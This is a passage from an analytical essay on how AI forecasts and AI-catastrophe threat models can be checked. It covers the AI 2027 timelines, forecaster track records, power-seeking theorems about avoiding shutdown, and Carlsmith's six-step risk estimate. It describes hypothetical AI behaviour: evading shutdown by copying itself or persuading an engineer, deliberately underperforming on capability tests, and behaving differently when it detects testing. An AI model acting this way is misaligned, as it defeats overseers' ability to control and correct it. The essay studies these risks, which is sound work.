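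The 1.7 is uncertain as well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate was that benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or its earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration is an illusion. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic made it redact had several plausible interpretations.

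Keeping only the histories close to 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact. If the model's central expectation was, say, 1.2, and METR's estimate is about as uncertain as the model's forecast, the sensible compromise is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at √(1.2 × 1.7), or about 1.43. A surprising measurement should move the forecast a long way, but usually not all the way.

Tadepalli doubts the figure for other reasons. He earlier showed that AI could explain nearly all of the acceleration if it made each researcher seven times faster. He later calculated that, with such a speedup, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts that its staff would agree. He also notes that Google DeepMind caught up on public benchmarks in late 2026, although many people thought its internal models were weaker. This would be odd if a company's pace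 depended mainly on having the best AI for research.

He argues that even if 1.7 is exactly right, it is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take decades think the obstacle comes after AI research is automated, for example in collecting data from other fields. The filtered histories can't settle this, because they are all built on the model's assumption that a superhuman AI researcher soon leads to AI that beats experts at everything.

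Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error in the model's parameters and structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The new dates deserve some trust if a few parameter values were too low, because the filter has corrected them. But if the model lacks something that happened in 2026, the filter will have picked parameter values that reproduce the effect of what is missing. For example, if Anthropic's researchers got far more computing power for experiments and METR credited some of the effect to AI, the filter would select histories in which AI is unusually good at research. Progress in those histories would keep accelerating after the extra computing power had stopped growing.

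One way to test the filtered model is to check something else that its surviving histories imply, such as the claim about research taste. In August, one of the forecasters mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results fit the filtered model, but they don't cover research whose value is hard to measure.

The forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive sometime in 2027, rather than simply adopting February 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

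### Forecasters without an explicit model

Most people who forecast AI don't run simulations. If they had predicted events as accurately as the modellers, there would be little reason to credit the models' equations for any success.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated the pace of progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months.

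He also scored his own predictions. In 2025 he predicted that AI would get 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, for which he predicted six hours by the end of 2026. Most forecasters had expected three hours, which AI reached in April.

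Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the older trend. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same progress from 10% would reach 20%, not 12%. Fixing these errors didn't require a simulation, and he says his forecasts improved once he did.

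AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Even AI 2027, which Todd calls one of the most accurate forecasts, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

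In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, 421 people made predictions about the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results. The last column below divides the actual rise by the rise that the median forecaster predicted, which makes it a rough cousin of the pace multiplier:

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise / predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
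| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

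The benchmark forecasts were good, considering they were made a year ahead, but the revenue forecasts were much too low. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. The starting revenue figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

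The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, and these can be graded with a proper scoring rule. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is

(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.258

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three outcomes are far too few to conclude that the forecasters had no skill, but this is the only part of the survey in the table where anyone can check the median probabilities directly.

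### How many separate tests were there?

AI 2027's grade draws on many predictions, but most of them share causes. A better model tends to score higher on several benchmarks at once and also brings in more revenue. If n predictions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent predictions. With 20 predictions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Todd's comparisons have the same weakness, because they all cover the same 18 months. Progress sped up during that time, so nearly everyone who had extended the older trend was too slow on nearly everything. A slowdown could have made the cautious forecasters look wise for equally thin reasons.

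The choice of questions matters too. Epoch AI says the AI Digest survey helps track something like the AI 2027 worldview, and about half of its questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Most of the participants came from the organisers' newsletter and followers on X, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. People with similar interests wrote the questions, which covered subjects where extending a trend often works.

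Forecasts of politics and culture have been less accurate. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents, but he expected far more AI propaganda than there was and wrongly predicted that the internet would split into ideological blocs. In AI 2027, China merges its AI efforts by mid-2026, but the country's leading companies still compete with one another. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly decide how AI develops, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks may be a poor guide to how accurate the next important forecasts will be.

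In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on real work, so a year of benchmark scores doesn't show which group is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

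Updating a forecast quickly can make it less accurate. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. In February, after one new model had reached about 12 hours, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her prediction was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's longest measurement in November was 27 hours. It used harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast currently looks better than her revised one.

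### Right date, wrong curve

AI 2027's dates may prove accurate even though the curve used to predict them had little support. METR (2026) warned in January that the successor model has the same weakness.

The good grade for time horizons doesn't change this. If we suppose again that horizons really double every 4.5 months, the AI 2027 curve would still have a multiplier of 0.92 after a year. The grade of 1.04 in February came less than a year after publication, and differences that small are well within the uncertainty of METR's measurements. So the grade wasn't a serious test of whether each doubling takes less time than the last.

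The arrival of a superhuman coder would be a clearer outcome, but it would be a single data point. Correcting mistakes in the original time-horizon model lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. If one arrives by then, the result will favour the uncorrected version over the corrected one by about 1.8 to 1.

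## How can a threat model be checked when the catastrophe has never happened?

Nobody can check a model of human extinction against the outcome, the way forecasters will eventually be able to check a predicted date for the superhuman coder. Critics therefore have to examine the model's assumptions and arithmetic, and separately test whichever steps they can. A lot of this criticism has addressed two kinds of threat model, theorems about power-seeking and estimates that multiply a chain of probabilities.

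### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The toy machine with four possible end states avoids being switched off under three quarters of the ways of assigning its rewards. Drawing the four rewards independently from one distribution gives the same answer, because each state is then equally likely to get the highest. If the machine's first action switches it off for good and its second lets it pick any of the other three states,

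P(the best end state lies behind the second action) = 3/4

Turner and colleagues can avoid assuming a distribution over reward functions. They start from any fixed list of rewards and count the ways of assigning them to states. In their theorems, "most reward functions" means most of these assignments, not most of the reward functions a developer is likely to choose.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* generalises the counting. Suppose an assignment of rewards makes being switched off the best outcome. Swapping the reward for being switched off with that of any of the other three states makes that other state the best. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore yields three that don't, and no two starting assignments yield the same one. The argument only needs a decision-maker whose choices change in the right way when someone changes its targets, not a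 perfect planner. Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli call such a decision-maker *retargetable*.

The generality is a weakness because the result covers systems that we wouldn't call ambitious. One of the paper's examples is a machine that picks an end state at random, and in the four-state case it also avoids shutdown three quarters of the time.

"Power" has a technical meaning in this work. For a state s, Turner and colleagues define it as

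POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in that state, and V*(s) is the total reward the best plan can collect from there. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much reward at the next moment counts compared with reward now. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a machine that is off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it is stuck in. A machine that can still choose among three end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

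Power here is the ability to get whatever one happens to want, and it need not come at anyone's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from anyone else.

### Which false assumptions do the work?

The original theorems assume an agent that plans perfectly, in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. The 2022 paper showed that dropping the assumption of perfect planning weakens the results only somewhat.

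How far ahead the agent looks matters more. The most general result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Suppose the second action leads to a corridor with its own reward, and the three end states lie beyond it. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the corridor with being switched off, so its chance of staying on falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

The assumption that matters most is the symmetry of the rewards. Suppose the designers add half a point to the reward for being switched off, while the other rewards still spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half the time, the shutdown reward is now above 1 and beats everything. The rest of the time, it has to beat three ordinary draws. Altogether,

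P(being switched off is best) = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5⁴)/4 ≈ 0.73

In one case, a modest bias in the rewards raised the chance of accepting shutdown from 25% to 73%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Symmetry also depends on what counts as a separate state. If the machine values the three other end states equally, there are only two rewards to compare, and the 3/4 becomes 1/2.

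### Thorstad, Gallow and Turner against the theorems

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems support the wrong premise. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many intelligent agents would probably pursue something so intensely that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded, not just that power would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps answer the objection that we could simply switch a hostile AI off, but it doesn't show that the AI would be hostile.

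He also tests the theorems with a thought experiment meant to break them. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can move between but never leave. If there are 297 dream states and three ordinary end states, the best of the 300 is in Dreamland 99% of the time. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, which would make the danger easy to remove. If we reply that a clever machine would see that the dream states are much the same, we are no longer counting states, which the original argument relied on.

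A defender of the theorem can reply that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways the machine cares about. The dream states then count as one outcome, as shutdown does, while the things the machine could do in the world still count as many. I think this preserves the intuition, but it makes the theorem depend on facts about training, because the mathematics doesn't determine which differences a trained system will care about.

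Thorstad's last objection is that the share of reassignments that favour staying on is informative only if training could easily have produced those reassignments. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Listing more crimes he could commit adds to the number of bad reassignments without making him any more likely to commit one.

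*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, makes a related objection to models that assume almost nothing about an AI's designers. Such models show at most that designers should use some judgement, but we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make.

Goals picked at random may share only a narrow range of behaviour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices random desires would favour. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's current desires, and keeping options open. The second fits a conjecture by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work made the worry about power-seeking famous. But Gallow thinks these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Disempowering humanity might even close off options, since it would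 leave fewer agents to interact with.

Turner has become one of the harsher critics of his own work. In an early online exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that an agent with one would resemble someone with a cheat sheet more than a skilled player. Turner defended his idealisation by comparing it to a spherical cow, where one starts with the simple shape and then works out which differences from real cows matter. Ngo answered that some simple models leave people understanding less than before. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring him had made the work far less useful.

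Turner mainly regrets how the papers use the word "reward". Developers use rewards to adjust an AI's network during training, so a reward shapes what the system learns without necessarily becoming its goal. Turner says the 2019 paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the goal, and the 2022 paper does so less. He still likes the mathematics and thinks the later paper has some chance of applying to realistic agents.

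He has also endorsed a broader attack on arguments that count possibilities. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and nearly every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Anyone who counted functions would therefore have wrongly predicted that the network would fail on new sums. Some defenders of counting reply that one should count the network's possible internal settings instead, because training tends to produce functions that many settings give. They may be right, but nobody knows how to do that count for a future AI.

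There is some evidence that training can go wrong in the relevant way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such cases come from very simple systems and fall far short of what a catastrophe requires. When he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That answer shows that the model could recognise the right thing to say, but it is weak evidence about how an AI would act over months of unsupervised work.

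The theorems show less than their titles suggest, but they are still useful. Some sceptics had argued that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine them with human instincts. The agents in the theorems have no instincts, yet many still avoid being switched off. The model can be quite unrealistic and still show that power-seeking is possible without human instincts. But it can't provide the probability that a real AI would seek power, which would require a theory of how training selects goals.

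### What would an informative model of extinction need?

One response is to ask for a better mathematical model. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, sets out some minimum requirements for a model that could help decide whether virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether this hypothesis is true.

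Their method is easiest to see in their example of a rocket. Suppose Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful for testing Bob's argument, but it has to let the Moon move. Kovarik and his co-authors went through a standard argument for extinction in the same way and arrived at five conditions:

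| What the model needs | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Its builders tried to make it reflect reality | Chess, as a model of a war between medieval kingdoms |
| The things people care about are not basic building blocks | A world where the agent has two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | An online conference venue made of fixed parts |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash |
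| The agent has a way around restrictions | A copy of Earth built inside the computer game *Minecraft* |

A model can meet the last condition in any of four ways. It can contain other agents who react flexibly, so that the AI can work through them. It can let the AI copy itself. It can put the restrictions inside the world, where the AI can tamper with them. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle could rub out the chalk. Or the model can contain possibilities that the AI's designers didn't know about.

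The four-state machine does badly on this list. "Switched off" is only the name of a state, and the machine's world has no parts to take apart and no people who could go extinct. At most, the model can inform the narrower claim that an agent may have reason to avoid being switched off.

It can at least be solved completely. Kovarik and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement for rigorous theory. A team of outstanding experts must be able to find the near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Simple decision problems and some kinds of poker qualify. The real world meets all five conditions in the table but is far too complicated to solve. Each condition makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that meets all of them may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it.

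The most informative experiments might require building the powerful AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

Their conclusion applies only to a single model that could evaluate the whole argument, and they allow that researchers could split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. They also assumed unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable. Someone estimating the risk from actual systems is asking a different question, and usually starts by splitting it into parts.

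### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In the table, "aligned" systems are ones that pursue only goals their designers intended.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
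|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI systems that plan and act as agents | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5.4% |
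| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, as the multiplication requires.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual figures are enough to double the result. If the first five become 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product is 10.4%, though none has risen by more than 12 percentage points. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 46% for any of these steps.

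The dispute over the theorems matters most for the third and fourth steps, since the usual argument for both is that power is useful for almost any goal. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might put each step at 10%, which reduces the overall probability to 0.2%. Someone who puts each at 95% gets 18%. The theorems don't give a probability for either step, so they can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

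### Do long chains push estimates down?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. A 50% chance at each gives about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

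Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier steps have happened. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. People also hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Somebody who never goes above 90% will give an event that is certain to happen at most a 53% chance if it has six steps, and 12% if it has twenty. Finally, people forget that other routes to the outcome may skip some of the steps.

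All three can affect an estimate like Carlsmith's. His fifth step, for example, assumes that misaligned systems have already sought power with serious consequences. A world where that has happened probably has weaker safeguards than ours, so an analyst who pictures today's institutions will set the probability too low.

But these are errors in choosing the numbers, and the multiplication is sound. Carlsmith made each step conditional on the earlier ones, and his 95% for the last step shows he was willing to use a high figure. He also limited his question to one kind of catastrophe before one date, so omitting other routes to disaster is a mistake only if readers take his answer as the total risk from AI.

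Breaking a problem into steps can also raise the risk estimate. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested treating catastrophe as the default and listing what has to go right to prevent it. If survival requires six successes with an 80% chance each, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk is 74%. The same reluctance to assign probabilities near 100% now makes the danger look larger. An analyst can check for this by estimating the risk both ways. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one set of probabilities needs more work.

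### What uncertainty about the steps does

A different worry is that Carlsmith used single figures for steps about which he was very unsure. Replacing each figure with a range seems as though it ought to change the answer. If errors in the steps are independent, it doesn't change the average:

E[p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[pₙ]

Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 20% or 80%, and we think the two values are equally likely. The average for each step is 50%. The product can be 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%. These average 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, but their median is 16%.

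With six such steps, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.4%. The mean is higher because a few combinations, in which most of the steps are likely, contribute much of it. An analyst who runs a simulation and reports the median instead of the mean can therefore report a risk four times smaller without having learned anything about AI. The mean is the right figure for the overall probability of the event.

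If the errors aren't independent, uncertainty does change the mean. Suppose we are unsure whether AI systems are generally hard to control, and this one fact makes all six steps 20% likely or all six 80% likely, with equal probability. The mean then rises from 1.6%, the product of the six average probabilities, to 13%. An analyst should therefore ask which steps' estimates would be wrong together.

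### Froolow's structural test

Trying a range of probabilities in a model cannot reveal a problem with the order of its steps. Froolow, a modeller with experience in health economics, examined this problem in 2023. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe follows if AI gets through every step in a single sequence. Froolow added other events that might happen before the AI catastrophe, such as researchers finding a complete solution to the alignment problem, a pandemic, or the rise of a totalitarian government.

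The dates came from a survey of people concerned about AI risk. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late. But the answers varied widely, and about a fifth of respondents put the solution before the catastrophe.

A simplified version shows how much this can matter. Suppose the catastrophe is expected around 2055 and the solution around 2060, each with an invented standard deviation of 15 years. If the two dates are independent, the solution comes first about 41% of the time, even though its expected date is five years later.

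Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from AI outside human control fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Delaying the invention of the AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk because researchers had more time to find a solution, an effect that Carlsmith's structure cannot represent.

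The drop to 6.7% combines the benefit of solving alignment in time with a shift of some of the probability to other disasters. The second effect is hardly reassuring, and the figure doesn't separate the two, so 6.7% shouldn't be treated as a correction to the original estimate. Froolow also assumed that alignment is solved in one step and that the danger then falls to zero. A solution that works only for some systems, or that some companies ignore, would reduce the risk less. Froolow doesn't claim that the new model is better overall, and notes that Carlsmith's more abstract version avoids some of these assumptions.

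Whether the estimated risk rises or falls also depends on which structural assumption an analyst relaxes. Adding a race against a solution lowers it, while adding routes to catastrophe that bypass Carlsmith's steps would raise it. The test is good evidence that structure can matter as much as the probabilities people argue about, but we can't infer much from it about whether a complete correction would raise or lower the estimate.

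### Writing down the assumptions and the routes

Companies also rely on simplified threat models when they decide whether an AI is safe to release, though they seldom present them that way. They typically test whether the AI can do tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, such as hacking a practice network, and treat its failure as evidence that it is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind this inference and defend them to outside experts.

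Testers of an existing AI mainly assume that they have thought of every serious route to harm, that an AI that fails the substitute task couldn't do the dangerous one, and that they have drawn out the AI's full abilities. The last assumption could be false because an AI might deliberately do badly on a test. Predicting the next AI's abilities takes further assumptions. Testers usually watch for milder "precursor" abilities, which helps only if these appear long enough before the dangerous ones for somebody to stop development.

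Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions when the threat is people misusing AI, because experts can imagine what a criminal would try. They see no current way to justify several of them when the threat is an AI acting on its own. They also want development to halt when the justifications are inadequate, so their rule might halt development of the most advanced systems. People who think the risk is small will reject that rule, but they could still accept the list of assumptions, which would make it much easier to find the one on which the two sides disagree.

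Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, want analysts to connect the causal scenario, from the source of danger to the harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each path is. Analysts usually do these two jobs separately. Companies publish many scores for what their models can do, but these scores are only inputs to a risk model. They don't cover who would misuse an ability, what those people would attack or what defences they would meet.

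Among the tools they borrow from older industries is the *fault tree*. An analyst starts with the harm and works backwards, marking where several failures must happen together and where any one of them is enough. This deals directly with Yudkowsky's complaint about forgotten routes. In the invented server story, the last step was a 10% chance that the AI avoided shutdown by copying itself elsewhere. Suppose it could also succeed by persuading an engineer to leave it running, with a 5% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

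1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

and the overall risk rises from 1% to 1.45%. The tree can't reveal a route that nobody thought of, but it gives critics an obvious place to add one. Touzet and colleagues also ask analysts to update the model as new test results and incidents come in.

### What can testing one link show?

Researchers can't run the whole sequence of events that leads to catastrophe, but they can test some of its steps. For example, the agent that hoarded keys showed on a small scale that a system can do well in training and still learn a goal its designers didn't intend, which is one part of Carlsmith's third step.

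Confirming one step can raise the overall probability only by a limited amount. If experiments proved Carlsmith's third step, its probability would go from 40% to 100%, and the product of all the steps from 5.1% to 12.8%. Proving the last step, which he already put at 95%, would raise the product only to 5.4%. As in any sensitivity analysis, the steps most worth testing are the ones people are unsure about.

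We can learn more from a negative result, because a chain of events has zero probability if any necessary step is impossible. If an AI can't copy itself to another computer, that rules out one route in the server story, but not the one through the engineer. Barnett and Thiergart's substitute tasks have the same problem, since an AI may find a way to do the dangerous thing without the ability being tested.

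Tests also rarely show that something is impossible. Suppose testers give an AI 300 chances to resist shutdown and it never does. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of resistance is still about 3/300, or 1%. A company that runs the AI a million times could therefore see up to 10,000 attempts, even if real use exactly resembles the test. The bound doesn't apply if the AI behaves differently when it can tell that it's being tested.

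A link can also be hard to test because of its place in the chain. Carlsmith's fourth step is about how powerful AI systems will behave once people have built them and found them hard to align. An experiment on a weaker AI measures related behavior, but its results may not carry over to those systems.

The fifth step, whether people could regain control after misaligned systems had already started taking power, is even harder to test. Experimenters can stage parts of this on an isolated network, but they can't ethically stage the rest. Lowering the step's probability from 40% to 10% reduces Carlsmith's product to 1.3%, and raising it to 90% increases the product to 11.6%.

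## How much weight should a flawed model get in a decision?

Carlsmith's six steps give a risk of 5.1% only if multiplying those steps is a reasonable way to estimate it. Every calculated risk comes with a condition like this, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put into a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A risk report gives P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the argument behind the estimate is sound (A). Someone making a decision needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not that argument is sound.

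Suppose a model puts the risk of some accident at one in a million. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is unsound, and in that case the risk is 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million, and ten of those eleven come from the chance of error. If the modeller refined the calculation and got a risk ten times smaller, the total would still be about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a mistake would cut it to 6.

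One in a thousand is not a pessimistic error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all checked as carefully as the top ones. They also cite a safety paper that put the chance of a particle collider at Brookhaven turning the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The paper's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the paper calculated.

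After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw in its safety case. The argument had counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. When they corrected the flaw, their estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, matters so much.

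That term is also the hardest to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it should be. An analyst can make almost any risk look serious by picking 1% without justifying it. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticizes a similar habit in other arguments about extreme risks, and says such probabilities need extensive argument. That is fair, but an analyst who picks zero needs an argument too, which is easy to give for some actions. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but since there is no plausible way for it to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

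### From "sound" to "adequate"

If A means that every assumption is true, P(A) is zero for any AI model, and the formula gives the model's estimate no weight at all. Ord and colleagues had seen this problem and asked only for theories and models that are *adequate*, in much the same sense as Parker's adequacy for purpose. They split A into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

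For the AI 2027 timelines model, the theory might be that time horizons track the kind of progress that matters. The model includes the choice of curve, and the faulty progress multiplier was in the calculation.

With a collider, the chance of error is small and the calculated risk is far smaller. With AI models the chance of error might be one half, and the formula then pulls the answer strongly towards whatever the analyst would have believed without the model. Suppose a funder in 2025 wants to know whether a superhuman coder will arrive by the end of 2027. She thinks the AI 2027 model has a 50% chance of being adequate for that question, and would otherwise say 5%. The original time-horizon version gave about 55% and the corrected one about 30%, so her answers are

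- 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 5% = 30% with the original
- 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% with the corrected version

Fixing the model moves her by half as much as it moves the model.

Doubt about the argument behind a one-in-a-billion risk estimate raises the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher, but doubt about Carlsmith's model can move his 5.1% estimate up or down. Someone who gives half the weight to his model and half to a fallback estimate ends up at about 3% if the fallback is 1%, and at about 13% if it is 20%.

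### Should anyone have acted on AI 2027?

In June 2025, titotal, a critic of AI 2027, reported seeing people base life decisions on the forecast. titotal does not object to toy models as an intellectual exercise, but thinks a model needs strong conceptual reasons or a good fit to existing data before anyone acts on it, and that AI 2027's model had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast because putting dates on shaky beliefs would "only cement overconfidence", and instead advised looking for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoiding ones that could go badly if the forecast is wrong.

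AI Futures Project replied that without a model people have only intuition, and that intuition plus a model is better. Lifland gives the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AI because it is too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while one who avoids any costly commitment because the future is so uncertain is in effect assuming that it could be close. Lifland says his explicit models seem much better than his earlier guesses, though he still adjusts their results by intuition.

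The project also favours robust plans, but asks what "extreme uncertainty" means. If it means that the AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it arrives during a three-year law degree is only 0.3%. Giving even a little weight to what people at AI companies expect makes that chance much higher (Lifland's illustrative figure is 10%). A student needs at least a rough estimate of this chance to follow titotal's advice.

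When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is risky too, so people have to work with rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to support their warning either.

There may also be no plan that is good under every timeline. Someone who wants to influence AI law might go to work for a state legislature right away if they expect human-level AI in three years, but spend a decade becoming an expert first if they expect it in thirty. A compromise between these plans could leave them with too little time if AI arrives in three years and too little expertise if it arrives in thirty.

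### Uncertainty is not safety

Some people go much further than titotal and treat a forecast's weakness as a reason not to worry. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the mistake as concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that we should go ahead with AI as well.

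Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and we wouldn't find that reassuring. He then tries three defences of Cowen's position:

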